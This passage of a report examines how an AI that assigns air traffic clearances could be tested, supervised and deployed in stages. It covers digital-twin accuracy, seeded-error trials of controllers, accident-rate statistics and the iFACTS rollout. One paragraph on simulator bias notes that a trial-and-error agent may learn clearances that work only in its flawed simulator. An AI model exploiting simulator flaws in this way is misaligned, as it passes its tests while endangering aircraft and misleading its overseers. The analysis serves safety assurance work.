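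Keane and colleagues check the twin in stages, so that an error at one stage doesn't get blamed on another. They compare the stored data with the real world, then the twin's replay with the stored data, and then the twin's predictions with the replay. In one error they describe, a controller tells a crew to descend when ready, but the system logs an order to descend now. The simulated aircraft then starts down too early, which looks like a fault in the aircraft model. The researchers correct such entries by using radar data to find when the real aircraft began its descent.

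To test the predictions, the researchers start the twin with the recorded position, altitude, route and clearances of each aircraft. They simulate what happens next and measure how far the simulated flight differs from the real one. They then repeat the simulation with BADA, the standard EUROCONTROL performance database. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* gives average errors from one week of July 2019 for descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace.

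| Quantity | Twin's average error | BADA's average error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.8 | 23.0 | 27% |
| Rate of descent (feet a minute) | 566 | 1,009 | 44% |

The twin is clearly better than BADA, but 566 feet a minute is still a large error for judging separation. If it lasted, the simulated aircraft would be 1,000 feet from its true altitude after 106 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for BADA's error. Descent is the hardest phase to predict because airlines and airspace procedures vary so much. These figures therefore probably overstate the error for climbs and level flight.

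A single prediction for each flight can't capture this variety, so the twin can also generate many plausible descents at random. The researchers compared these with real descents kept out of the training data. For the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158, which means that the shares of simulated and real flights that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds, which is how far the simulated times would have to shift on average to match the real ones.

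Nobody has set a pass mark for these distances. The researchers judged them partly by whether the simulated and real curves looked alike. Their minimum standard for single predictions is to beat BADA, which is a weak test in a phase of flight where BADA can be badly wrong. The test week also falls within the three months of 2019 that supplied the training flights, so it can't show how well the twin predicts traffic in winter or under airlines' current procedures.

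Some published error figures for the twin are much smaller. In the three exam exercises, its aircraft were on average within 0.3 NM and 40 feet of their positions in the training college's simulator. These figures show that the agents took nearly the same exam as human trainees, but they provide no evidence about real aircraft. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is accurate enough for training and testing agents.

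### How a biased simulator can pass a bad agent

The direct climb to flight level 360 is safe only if the jet climbs at 1,250 feet a minute or more. Suppose climb rates in the digital twin follow a bell curve, and real climb rates differ from them in one of two ways. These numbers are invented to show the effect.

| Climb rates | Average (feet a minute) | Standard deviation | Too slow for the direct climb |
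|---|---|---|---|
| In the twin | 1,500 | 100 | 0.6% |
| In reality, if jets are slower | 1,350 | 100 | 16% |
| In reality, if jets vary more | 1,500 | 200 | 11% |

If real jets were slower than those in the twin, an agent that always chose the direct climb would fail six times in 1,000 simulated climbs but about 160 times in 1,000 real ones. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one day of computing covers 1,200 hours of traffic. Running more simulations would make the estimated failure rate more precise but would not correct it, because every simulated hour would contain the same error.

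The problem in the last row of the table is easier to miss because a check on average climb rates wouldn't detect it. Comparing whole distributions, as the Bluebird researchers do, is a partial defence. The distributions have to match for each type of aircraft and each phase of flight, since a good match for the 737 in descent doesn't show that the twin is accurate for a heavily loaded long-haul jet in a climb. The twin also doesn't yet adjust when radar shows that an individual aircraft is climbing slowly.

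Training the agent in the same simulator makes the problem worse. An agent that learns by trial and error gets the same reward for a clearance that works only in the twin as for one that would work anywhere. Over many thousands of attempts, it will tend to find clearances that work only in the twin if they save time or fuel. The final test should therefore use a simulator with a different model of aircraft performance, or at least one with slower and more varied climb rates than those the agent trained on. An agent that maintains ensured separation should pass easily, because its clearances don't depend on the climb rate.

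### Storms, emergencies and failed equipment

Recorded traffic comes mostly from ordinary days, and the Bluebird researchers exclude emergency, military and police flights from their data, so testers have to create rare events themselves. In the twin, they still have to manually set up radio failures, losses of cabin pressure and aircraft straying into the sector, although the team plans to automate these. They can also make the simulated pilots misunderstand a clearance. The team planned to add storms, and Cannon told CANSO that it was adding weather simulations.

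The researchers also use large language models to write traffic scenarios from short descriptions, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path. In tests that asked for scenarios without conflicts between aircraft, GPT-5 met every requirement after the software pointed out its errors and let it try again. For more complicated requests, the researchers propose that controllers judge whether the scenario matches the description. This method could produce far more varied scenarios than instructors have time to write, but someone still has to decide which dangers the scenarios should include.

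Testers could derive a basic set of tests from the hazards and safeguards of the job. The expected responses below are proposals that no regulator has adopted.

| Event | What testers simulate | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Crews refuse headings and ask to go around the cloud | Recognise that it is leaving its operational domain and hand flights back early |
| Loss of cabin pressure | A jet at 360 descends at 6,000 feet a minute without a clearance | Move traffic out of its way and not assume that it will level off |
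| Radio failure | One aircraft stops responding | Keep others clear of every path it might follow |
| Wrong altitude | A transponder reports 1,000 feet too low | Question the altitude if a pilot's report contradicts it |
| Frozen radar data | Positions stop updating for 30 seconds | Stop issuing clearances and raise an alarm |
| AI failure | The AI stops in heavy traffic | Leave every flight safely separated for long enough to hand over |

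These cases need tight time limits. The jet that loses cabin pressure descends 1,000 feet every ten seconds. An airliner at 480 knots travels 4 NM while the radar picture is frozen, which is most of the separation minimum. For radio failure, testers could run a version of the 15-minute check that Kent and colleagues built into Mallard.

Testing an arrival sequencer would be harder. The twin represents the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form. It doesn't support holding patterns or conditional speed instructions, such as flying at 220 knots from 12 miles before a given point, and it treats "this speed or less" as "exactly this speed". Approach controllers use holding patterns and both kinds of speed instruction to space arrivals. A good result in the twin would therefore be much stronger evidence for an AI that assigns altitudes en route than for one that decides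 the landing order.

### Has the live shadow trial taken place?

Project Bluebird's researchers have long planned to finish with a shadow trial. Cannon said the aim was to run live trials by the end of the project in 2026 (IBTimes UK). As Karp and Iannotta describe the plan, an agent would receive the same live information as the controllers at Swanwick, the centre that handles London's en-route traffic. It would instruct simulated aircraft in the twin, and the researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. Data would flow only outwards from the operations room, so nothing the agent did could reach a controller's screen or a real aircraft.

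By early 2026 the team had the live data feed, but Keane and colleagues still listed the trial as an aim. Two later accounts don't mention a trial: NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) and Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (August 2026), by a project researcher. No result appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The trial may have taken place without an announcement, but nobody outside the project can yet use it as evidence. Cannon's interview with CANSO does mention an agent's "live trial", which seems to mean the simulator exam.

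The shadow trial would be worth running even if the agent had already done well in the twin. Stored data have been cleaned and corrected, while live data can arrive late, have gaps, or include an outdated flight plan. Keane and colleagues want the connection between agent and twin to respond within one radar update, about six seconds, and propose a warning whenever the data are too old. The trial would show how often those warnings occur in a normal week and whether the agent detects them.

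With recorded traffic, the twin can give the agent only the forecast while flying the simulated aircraft through winds that meteorologists reconstructed afterwards. In a live trial the reconstruction doesn't exist yet, so the simulated aircraft have to fly through forecast winds as well. If the agent plans with the same forecast, the trial can't test how it copes when the forecast is wrong. The researchers could rerun the session later with the reconstructed winds and see whether any clearance that had looked safe no longer did.

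### What the real traffic cannot reveal

Suppose that during a shadow trial the controller stops the climbing jet at flight level 330, while the AI would have cleared it straight to 360. The jet levels off at 330, so radar records how fast it climbed to that level but not how it would have climbed through 340. Judging whether the AI's clearance was safe therefore depends on the twin's simulation of the rest of the climb, and any bias in the twin's climb rates could make that judgment wrong.

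Such differences soon accumulate. If the AI and the controller would choose the same clearance 95% of the time, and the sector needs one clearance a minute, the chance that they have agreed on every clearance is 49% after 14 minutes and 5% after an hour. After the first difference, they are handling different traffic. The controller's later clearances are meant for a jet at 330 and may make no sense for the AI's jet at 360, so it is no longer fair to compare their clearances one by one.

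The neighbouring sectors cause a similar difficulty, because their traffic continues to follow real events. If the AI delivers an aircraft two minutes early, the next controller can't slow it down or call to object, and the other aircraft there won't make room for it.

Researchers can return the AI to the real traffic picture after every decision, so that it always faces a genuine situation but never deals with the consequences of its own clearances. Or they can let its simulated sector run on, which tests a whole sequence of decisions, but in traffic that diverges further and further from the real traffic. Using both designs would help to distinguish bad individual clearances from plans that go wrong over time. The first would reveal Hawk's failures to ensure separation, if instructors reviewed the clearances, and the second would reveal any tendency to issue clearances that cause problems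 later.

Most conflicts have several safe solutions, so an AI that disagrees with the controller is not necessarily wrong. In the MAHALO experiments, most controllers did not even solve the same conflict the same way twice. Instructors would therefore have to review the differences without knowing which solution came from the AI.

Past flights can fill part of the gap. The 20 million records should include many jets of the same type that a controller did clear straight to their cruising level, and researchers can look up how fast they climbed. But controllers tend to give direct climbs to aircraft they expect to climb well, and stop the doubtful ones lower down. The recorded direct climbs will therefore look safer than the ones an AI would add if it cleared every jet this way. To correct for this, researchers would need to know why controllers made each choice, which radar data don't record.

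## How much evidence would show that the supervision works?

Tests of the AI alone leave out the controller who would supervise it. A service provider also needs to know how often the two together would fail to prevent an accident. That rate can be judged against the limit in EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), which allows air traffic management in Europe to contribute directly to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in every 65 million hours flown by commercial aircraft. A contribution is direct if the accident would not have happened without it.

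### Where the target comes from

EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) explains the calculation. Analysts took the yearly number of accidents from 1988 to 1999, attributed 2% of them directly to air traffic management, and divided the result by the flight hours they expected in 2015. They used future traffic because European strategy did not allow the number of accidents to rise as traffic grew. An illustrative calculation in a EUROCONTROL draft, *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, gave 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 60% higher, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure.

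The target's legal standing has weakened. EU law adopted EUROCONTROL's requirement, but Regulation 2017/373 replaced it in January 2020. Plateaux (2020), in *L’application du règlement d’exécution (UE) 2017/373 IR ATM/ANS*, a note from France's civil aviation technical service, explains that the older rules judged a change against absolute targets, while the new regulation judges it by whether the system will be as safe as before. The new test has no numerical target. Plateaux argues that a provider still needs its own overall target to judge new risks, and *Quantitative Safety Levels* describes countries and providers using the EUROCONTROL figure to set theirs.

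The figure also covers all of a country's air traffic management, so an AI that issues clearances could account for only part of it. EUROCONTROL leaves others to decide how to divide it. If a provider allowed the AI a tenth of the total, the AI's limit would be one accident in about 650 million flight hours.

### Counting accident-free hours

Suppose accidents happen at random at a steady rate of λ per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a provider needs enough accident-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

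T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the full European target, it gives about 193 million flight hours.

The Maastricht centre handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). EUROCONTROL's *Annual Report 2020* gives 667,596 flight hours for 1,862,754 flights in 2019, an average of 21.5 minutes each. If that average still holds, Maastricht controls about 656,000 flight hours a year and would need 295 years without an accident. Even at the European average of 31 minutes per flight (ansperformance.eu, *Transit time*), it would need about 205 years.

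If the AI handled only one flight in ten, the evidence would take almost 3,000 years to collect instead of 295. Ten centres of Maastricht's size could collect the full 193 million hours in 30 years, but only if they all ran the same AI in similar traffic. Strictly, the count would start again whenever developers retrained the AI.

A decade without an accident would be weak evidence that the supervision works. At the target accident rate, the Maastricht control centre would have one accident about every 98 years on average. If its true rate were ten times the target, it would still have a 36% chance of going a decade without one.

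### Events that come before accidents

Providers therefore count more frequent events, such as losses of separation, conflict alerts on the ground and TCAS orders in the cockpit. To turn such a count into an accident rate, they need a second number:

accident rate = rate of precursor events × chance that one ends in an accident

An AI could change both how often aircraft lose separation and how likely each loss of separation is to end in a collision. Suppose it halves the number of losses, but the supervising controller is slower to notice the remaining ones, which become three times as likely to end in a collision. The risk of collision then rises by 50%, even though there are fewer losses of separation. We can't estimate the new likelihood of collision after a loss of separation from past data, because those data come from controllers who were making the decisions themselves.

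The more serious precursors are also too rare at a single centre to show whether the supervision works. Maastricht recorded no significant safety events in 2025. ATC Network's *Record traffic and continued strong performance at EUROCONTROL MUAC over summer period* reports that the centre had no incidents of severity A or B, the two highest grades, that summer. By the rule of three, a year with no such events is compatible with a long-run average of up to three a year. If an AI doubled the average from one to two, the centre would still have a 14% chance of a year without one.

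Grading an incident takes judgement as well. Two aircraft that pass 3 NM apart have kept more than half of the 5 NM minimum. On EUROCONTROL's scale, that is a "significant" incident if the controller or crew had the situation under control and could fully recover, and a "major" one if they did not have it fully under control. Investigators might find it hard to decide which was the case when a controller was supervising an AI.

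CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026) argues that losses of separation are becoming a weaker guide to collision risk. They are getting rarer, some involve little danger, and some encounters are dangerous even though the aircraft keep the minimum separation. An AI that learned only to avoid losses of separation could create more of these dangerous encounters by routinely letting aircraft pass 5.1 NM apart, just above a 5 NM minimum.

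CANSO proposes a supplementary measure called time to conflict. Software projects the paths of two aircraft, assuming nobody intervenes, and calculates how close they would come and how soon. This method may find thousands of risky encounters a day, so a provider could build a detailed baseline before introducing an AI. CANSO reports early research in which the highest-ranked encounters tended to match the results of fuller collision models, but it wants further work that includes what happened next.

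The measure shows how often aircraft depend on someone acting, but not how reliably people do. It can also penalise good technique if, like some conflict alerts, it ignores the altitudes aircraft have been cleared to. An AI that levelled climbing jets off safely below other traffic might then trigger more warnings than one that took risks.

Each time a controller corrects a supervised AI, providers could also record how much time remained before the aircraft would have lost separation. If the usual time falls from 90 seconds to 40, the margin has shrunk, even if the number of losses hasn't changed.

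### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Simulators can produce flight hours much faster than real traffic. Project Bluebird's digital twin runs at 50 times real speed, so a simulated sector with 12 aircraft produces 600 flight hours for every hour of computing. With 100 computers, simulating 193 million flight hours would take about four and a half months. But that would only test whether the accident rate was below the target. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 simulated accidents, which would require 33 times as many flight hours if accidents occurred at the target rate.

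Researchers have methods that need far fewer runs. Most build on Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a scenario many times with random variations. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) cites a 2009 study that used Monte Carlo simulation to assess accident risk in air traffic.

One refinement, importance sampling, makes the dangerous condition more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose 0.6% of jets in the simulator normally climb too slowly for a direct clearance to flight level 360, and 8% of those slow climbs lead to a loss of separation. A thousand ordinary simulated climbs would probably produce no losses. If testers make half the jets slow, a thousand climbs would produce about 40. Each loss then counts as 0.006 / 0.5 = 0.012 of a loss, which gives an estimated rate of 0.48 per 1,000 climbs.

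Another method, splitting, breaks an accident into stages. Suppose a collision requires four things to go wrong in turn, each with a chance of one in 100. The overall chance is one in 100 million, so seeing 100 collisions directly would take ten billion simulation runs. With splitting, the computer saves the runs in which the first thing goes wrong, restarts many copies from that point, and does the same at each later stage. With 10,000 runs per stage, about 100 runs get through each stage, and the total is only 40,000 runs.

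Search programs look for the combination of winds, delays and pilot responses most likely to make the AI fail. They are good at finding weaknesses for engineers to fix, but they don't show how often each failure would occur.

Any bias in the simulator also biases the estimates from all these methods. If 0.6% of jets climb too slowly in the simulator but 16% do in reality, the importance-sampling estimate is too low by a factor of 27. Real controllers also can't work through millions of simulated hours, so the simulation has to use an assumed rate at which the supervisor catches errors. Only experiments with people can measure that rate.

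### Testing the controller with seeded errors

European rules allow such a figure in a safety argument. According to SKYbrary's summary, a provider may state its safety criteria as a level of risk or as another measure related to risk. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017) calls such measures proxies and gives the human error rate in a simulation as one example. A proxy must have a causal link to harm, be measurable, and be separate enough from other proxies to be assessed independently.

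In a seeded-error trial, testers have the AI issue wrong clearances in a simulator and count how many the controller corrects. If controllers truly catch a share *c* of such errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* errors is cⁿ. A perfect score supports a catch rate of at least *c* with 95% confidence once that chance is 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)

| Catch rate to support | Errors needed if controllers miss none | Errors needed if they miss one |
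|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The provider has to decide before the trial how many errors to include and how many misses to allow. Otherwise, a provider whose controllers catch exactly 95% of errors on average could keep repeating the 59-error trial, and would have a 40% chance of at least one perfect score in ten attempts. Even a group that catches 99% of errors on average has only a 55% chance of catching all 59, so a larger trial that allows a few misses is fairer.

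The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which would be roughly true if each error faced a different controller. It is cheaper to give 12 controllers 25 errors each, for 300 in total. But if some controllers are better than others, the 25 results from one person partly repeat the same information. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of errors per controller and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike one person's results are. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the 300 trials are worth about 88. A perfect score then supports a catch rate of about 97% instead of 99%. A perfect score also gives testers no way to estimate ρ, so they have to take it from other trials or assume it.

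Testing each controller on more errors can't make up for testing too few controllers. Suppose one controller in 20 never notices a slow climb. A group of 12 has a 54% chance of including no controllers like this, whether each member faces five slow climbs or 500.

Controllers' expectations also distort the result. If an AI issues one clearance a minute and one in 1,000 is wrong, the controller supervising it faces an error about every 17 hours. Seeding 299 errors at that rate would take almost 5,000 hours of simulation. Seeding one every 20 minutes would cut that to about 100 hours, but the controllers would soon learn that errors are common and start looking for them. Their score would then show how well they catch errors when they expect them, rather than after weeks without one.

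A provider with 300 controllers could avoid much of this by hiding one error in each person's yearly simulator training, which would yield 300 results a year, each from a different person. Controllers would talk to each other, so the type and timing of the errors would have to vary.

In approval mode, testers could even use live traffic. The AI would occasionally propose a wrong clearance, and the software would block it if the controller accepted. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans. The false proposals would take attention from real aircraft, so the provider would have to assess that risk first. The method can't work for delegated flights, because the AI would have to send the wrong clearance to a real crew.

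The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of errors in the trial. Suppose controllers catch 99% of clearances to an occupied level but only 70% of slow climbs. A trial with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of about 85%. If nine out of ten errors in live traffic are slow climbs, the real rate is 73%. Testing five kinds of error separately, with 59 trials each, takes 295 trials, almost as many as a single test of a 99% rate. Separate tests also show which errors controllers tend to miss.

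Testers also have to define what counts as a supervisor catching an error. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) points out that a simulator exercise without a collision isn't necessarily a success. A correction should therefore count only if it comes in time and once again ensures separation between the aircraft.

The trial must include good clearances as well as dangerous ones, because a supervisor who rejected every clearance would catch every dangerous one. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can also introduce errors. Suppose an AI issues a million clearances, of which 100 are dangerous, and controllers catch 95 of those. If they also replace 2% of the good clearances with their own, and one in 1,000 of the replacements is dangerous, they add about 20 dangerous clearances to the five they missed.

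### When the same situation defeats both

Leaving those false rejections aside, the simplest estimate of the rate of uncorrected errors is the AI's error rate multiplied by the controller's miss rate. With 100 dangerous clearances per million and a 5% miss rate, five per million go uncorrected. If the AI issues one clearance a minute across 12 aircraft, each aircraft receives five an hour, which gives 25 uncorrected errors per million flight hours. The European target is at most 0.0155 accidents per million flight hours. To meet it, no more than about one in 1,600 uncorrected errors could end in an accident, given the other safeguards and the fact that two aircraft at the same altitude usually miss each other by chance. If controllers caught 99% of the dangerous clearances, the limit would be about one in 320.

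That multiplication is correct only if the AI is equally likely to make an error in situations the controller finds easy and situations the controller finds hard. But a crowded sector with several climbing aircraft may be hard for both. In the invented example below, a tenth of situations are hard, and the AI's overall error rate and the controller's average miss rate are the same as before.

| | Easy situations | Hard situations | All situations |
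|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous AI clearances | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Controller's miss rate | 2% | 32% | 5% on average |
| Uncorrected errors | 0.4 | 26.2 | 26.6 |

Simple multiplication predicts five uncorrected errors, but the true number is more than five times as high. The controller misses 5% of errors averaged over all situations, but 27% of the errors that this AI makes. In general,

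uncorrected error rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the AI and the controller struggle with the same situations. It can be negative. Any controller recognises a "Mayday" call, for example, so an AI whose mistakes were mostly about emergencies might be easier to supervise than its error rate suggests.

This is a problem for using the catch rate as a proxy under EASA's guidance, because the catch rate and the AI's error rate are too closely linked to assess independently. Testers can largely avoid the problem by seeding errors that the AI made in simulators and shadow trials, in the same traffic where it made them. Such a trial measures the 27% directly. The result may still be too optimistic, because people had to find those errors before testers could seed them, and the errors people overlooked are probably harder to catch.

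Controllers can also miss a larger share of errors when the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose developers cut the AI's errors from one in 1,000 clearances to one in 10,000, and controllers, who now see fewer errors, miss 30% of them instead of 5%. Uncorrected errors fall from 50 per million clearances to 30, a drop of 40%. If the miss rate had stayed at 5%, they would have fallen by 90%. A provider therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured with an older, less reliable version still applies.

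### Safe compared with what?

Judging whether the supervision works takes a standard as well as good measurements. The standard could require an AI and its supervisor to be as safe as today's controllers, safer than them, or no worse than them on any type of hazard. The invented figures below show losses of separation per million flight hours.

| Cause | Controllers today | Supervised AI |
|---|---|---|
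| Overlooked aircraft nearby | 8 | 2 |
| Misheard clearance | 5 | 3 |
| Climb slower than expected | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

If all losses of separation are equally dangerous, the AI is 27% safer overall. It would fail a standard that required the total to halve, and also the hazard-by-hazard standard, because losses caused by slow climbs have tripled.

European law generally requires a changed system to be "as safe as before", but a provider may justify a temporary reduction in safety by a later improvement, or a permanent reduction by "other beneficial consequences", as long as the risk stays acceptable. A provider might try to count saved fuel among those benefits. Plateaux records that providers opposed the standard during consultation. Some objected that no method could measure a level of safety objectively, and France's provider called the idea academic. EASA kept the standard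 but made it more flexible. Plateaux concludes that a comparison with the past is enough alone only in simple cases, where a change brings no new risks and the starting level of safety is known to be good enough. An AI that issues clearances brings new kinds of error, so its provider would probably have to meet an absolute safety target as well.

Supporters of a stricter standard can point to traffic growth. If an AI allowed 110 flights an hour through a sector instead of 75, the same risk per flight would mean 47% more accidents. EUROCONTROL's target followed this logic. At the 3.6% annual growth in its baseline forecast, traffic doubles in about 20 years, so the accident rate has to halve to keep the number of accidents constant. But requiring large improvements could keep out an AI that was slightly safer and also reduced delays.

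Showing that an AI is safer than controllers can be easier than showing that it is at most 10% worse, because a large difference takes fewer events to detect. If an AI halves losses of separation, a provider would need about 39 losses under controllers alone and 19 over the same number of flight hours with the AI to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence. If the AI is exactly as safe as controllers, showing that it is at most 10% worse takes about 1,360 losses in each period. A provider could reach that number much sooner by counting time-to-conflict encounters, but would then be comparing exposure to danger instead of failures to resolve it.

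Both comparisons need a baseline from the same sector at similar traffic levels. Reported incidents are a poor source for it. EASA counted 34,460 occurrence records involving air traffic management and navigation services for 2019–2023, of which 2,453 listed human factors as a contributing cause, including one accident and 36 serious incidents. These counts are not adjusted for flight hours, and they depend on people filing reports. An AI system that logged every loss of separation automatically could look worse than controllers because fewer events went unrecorded. The provider should instead build the baseline by running the same detection software on radar records from before the change.

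The hazard-by-hazard standard requires more detail than existing categories provide. EASA puts all separation-related occurrences under "airborne collision" regardless of cause. Its *The common European risk classification scheme* likewise scores an event by the accident it could most likely have become. A slow climb and a misheard altitude are therefore grouped together, so a provider would have to reclassify its past events by cause to apply the standard.

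Comparing each risk separately would take more work, but it would reveal differences that a total hides. The risks in *EUROCONTROL TOP 5 Operational Safety Priorities* include the "Controller Blind Spot", in which a controller overlooks an aircraft close to the one receiving a clearance, and flights without a transponder. Software that checks every pair of aircraft should do well on blind spots but could do badly on flights without a transponder. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2019-04* (2019) suggested organising such comparisons with a risk model for each type of accident, covering both the accidents air traffic management prevents and those it contributes to when it fails.

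If this standard is treated as a veto, though, it could block a change that prevents more accidents than it causes. In a similar case from EASA's guidance on proxies, the turning blades of a wind farm near an airport distract tower controllers. Darker glass reduces the flicker but also makes aircraft harder to see, so some of the extra human error remains. The provider can improve the radar to compensate, but it can't add a radar risk to a human error rate, so it must rely on judgement to claim that the better radar outweighs the remaining error.

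Another approach would base the spacing between aircraft on the evidence. Lacher and colleagues point to a proposed standard called Required Conflict Management Performance, under which the regulator would set an automated system's minimum separation according to its performance. They have aircraft operators in mind, but a control centre could similarly keep AI-controlled flights 7 NM apart instead of 5 until it had better data. The wider spacing would give the supervisor more time but reduce capacity somewhat.

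For a first version, the hazard-by-hazard comparison is the most useful of the three standards, even if a regulator allows exceptions. The provider could use the tripled rate of slow-climb losses in the table to decide what to fix and which errors to seed in the next trial. If it looked only at the lower total, it could conclude that nothing needed attention.

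## In what steps should use widen, and what should halt it?

Once a service provider knows which of the AI's errors its controllers miss, it has to decide where to use the AI next and when to withdraw it. Air traffic control already has a routine for introducing other changes. According to NATS's *What happens when an airspace change goes live* (2026), the company may reduce traffic in the affected sectors and sometimes in their neighbours. It then monitors controllers' workload and awareness for a few weeks and lets traffic rise in steps. EUROCONTROL has a standing Transition Plan that coordinates these temporary cuts across Europe, so that each country has notice of its neighbours' new systems.

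### Five stages

The table adapts that routine to an AI that assigns altitudes. "Rule" marks a duty under existing European and British law, "plan" a project's publicly stated intention, and "practice" something NATS has done when introducing other changes. Unmarked entries are inferences from the evidence on testing and supervision, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Stage | Permitted conditions | Staffing | Evidence needed to enter | Events that force a step back |
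|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow trial | Live data in, no clearances out (plan) | Normal team, who don't see the AI's choices | A pass in the simulator exam; good results on recorded traffic and rare events | The AI fails to notice late or frozen data |
| 2. Advice | One sector, with less traffic for the first weeks (practice) | Full team, all formally assessed (practice) | Safety assessment (rule); instructors' blind review of the shadow trial | The same unsafe proposal recurs; workload passes the agreed level |
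| 3. Approval mode in quiet traffic | Traffic below the manual limit; independent check working | Full team, plus a standby team (practice) | New safety assessment (rule); seeded-error trial passed for each kind of error | A controller accepts a dangerous clearance; checking shrinks to a glance |
| 4. Delegated simple flights | Quiet periods such as nights (plan); flights unlikely to meet the controller's own | Full team, with some flights kept for manual control | New safety assessment (rule); simulator trials of errors on delegated flights; handover drills | The AI causes a loss of separation; a handover takes too long |
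| 5. Busier sectors | Traffic rises in steps (practice), up to the manual limit | Enough people to run the sector without the AI | New safety assessment (rule); new catch rates at each traffic level | Corrections come later than before; workload passes the agreed level |

Approval comes before delegation, as in the plans for ARGOS, so that controllers can stop bad clearances before they go out. The fifth stage needs its own catch rates, because those measured on quiet nights may not hold in busy traffic. An AI that sequences arrivals should stay at the second stage for much longer, proposing only the order, because controllers near the runway have little time to take over.

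A step back should normally apply to the sector where the trouble occurred. If the cause is in the AI, such as a climb forecast that is wrong for heavy jets, every sector using the same version should step back together.

### How NATS introduced iFACTS

The best-documented precedent is iFACTS, a set of prediction tools that NATS introduced at its Swanwick control centre in 2011. It predicts each aircraft's path up to 18 minutes ahead. One display plots pairs of aircraft by how close they will pass and how soon, and controllers can test a possible clearance before giving it. The tools don't choose clearances, so iFACTS would reach only the second stage in the table above.

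Even so, the tools took six years and eight months to go from first specification work to full operation, and they arrived about three years late. FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts* gave the planned start as the winter of 2008–09. Chapman's *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, a presentation from the developer Altran, dates the first specification work to April 2005 and full operation, on all sectors with all controllers, to December 2011.

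Part of the effort went into mathematical proof. The developers wrote a specification of more than 4,000 pages in a formal notation, and their tools generated 152,927 conditions that had to hold for the program to be free of faults such as dividing by zero. Software proved almost 99% of them automatically. Such proofs show that a program won't crash in certain ways, but not that its predictions are accurate or that controllers will use them well. NATS validated the human side separately, in six steps. *Challenges that face validation of the new ATC system* (Subotic, 2009) presented these steps two years before the system entered full service. No one can write an equivalent specification for a trained neural network, so more of the evidence for an AI that uses one has to come from trials.

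NATS gave 480 staff about 30,000 hours of training during the changeover, or about 62 hours each. Its results for that year don't give the size of any traffic cut at Swanwick. The method appears in a description of a parallel project at the Prestwick centre, where NATS was replacing paper flight strips with electronic flight data.

The first attempt at Prestwick failed, and NATS temporarily withdrew the system, partly because of workload. According to Turley and Janes (2015), in *Using workload data to manage the deployment of change*, the company had missed that traffic would feel heavier in live operations than in the simulator, which left out interruptions to the planner such as phone calls. Controllers also reported poor awareness of the traffic more often with the new system than with the old one at similar levels of workload.

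For the second attempt, NATS used a workload scale built from more than 18,000 ratings by working controllers. It put the system into what it called limited operational service, with supervisors keeping workload at or below "low-moderate". After each session, controllers rated their workload and awareness. A second team with paper strips stood by throughout so that the supervisor or the controllers could return to the old system at any moment. NATS gradually raised the workload limit and removed the paper team after a few months.

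In limited service, 90% of the awareness ratings were "good" or better, compared with 91% in the baseline. But supervisors were holding workload down, so if the baseline came from ordinary traffic, the new system matched the old one only under a lighter workload. Controllers also can't report an aircraft they never noticed, so trials of an AI need seeded errors, planted to test whether controllers catch them, as well as ratings.

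Turley and Janes list iFACTS among the projects for which NATS repeated this process. But iFACTS was in full service at Swanwick by the end of 2011, before electronic flight data succeeded at Prestwick in 2012, so Swanwick may have used only part of the method.

The effect on delay was clear. The table uses NATS's figures for delay that the company itself caused.

| Year to March | Stage of iFACTS | Average delay per flight (seconds) |
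|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Before full service | 4.3 |
| 2012 | Changeover | 7.3 |
| 2013 | After | 1.4 |

If the changeover caused the whole rise of three seconds per flight, it added about 1,830 hours of delay across 2.2 million flights. The following year's delay was 2.9 seconds below the starting level, which saved about 1,690 hours. At that rate, the saving would offset the added delay in about 13 months. But not all of the saving came from iFACTS. NATS's *Lowest level of flight delays since records began* (2012) also mentions smarter use of staff, and Airport Suppliers' *Air Traffic Control Services* reports that UK traffic fell by 1.3% in 2012, to more than 13% below its 2007 peak.

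The safety result is less informative. In the changeover year, NATS was responsible for no risk-bearing near misses, for the fourth year in a row. Because the count was already zero, it couldn't show an improvement, and it could easily miss a small deterioration in safety.

NATS has continued to introduce new systems gradually. When it put an electronic strip system into its London terminal centre in 2018, it reduced traffic through the affected sectors for the first 20 days, and NATS (2018) reported slightly less delay than forecast from one of the larger steps. At Prestwick, according to International Airport Review, NATS spent ten months training over 110 controllers on another new system, and they used it at increasingly busy times before the full switch. NATS also advised Hong Kong to introduce its new system in phases, and the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department began with one control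 tower for limited hours each day.

### Three layers of oversight

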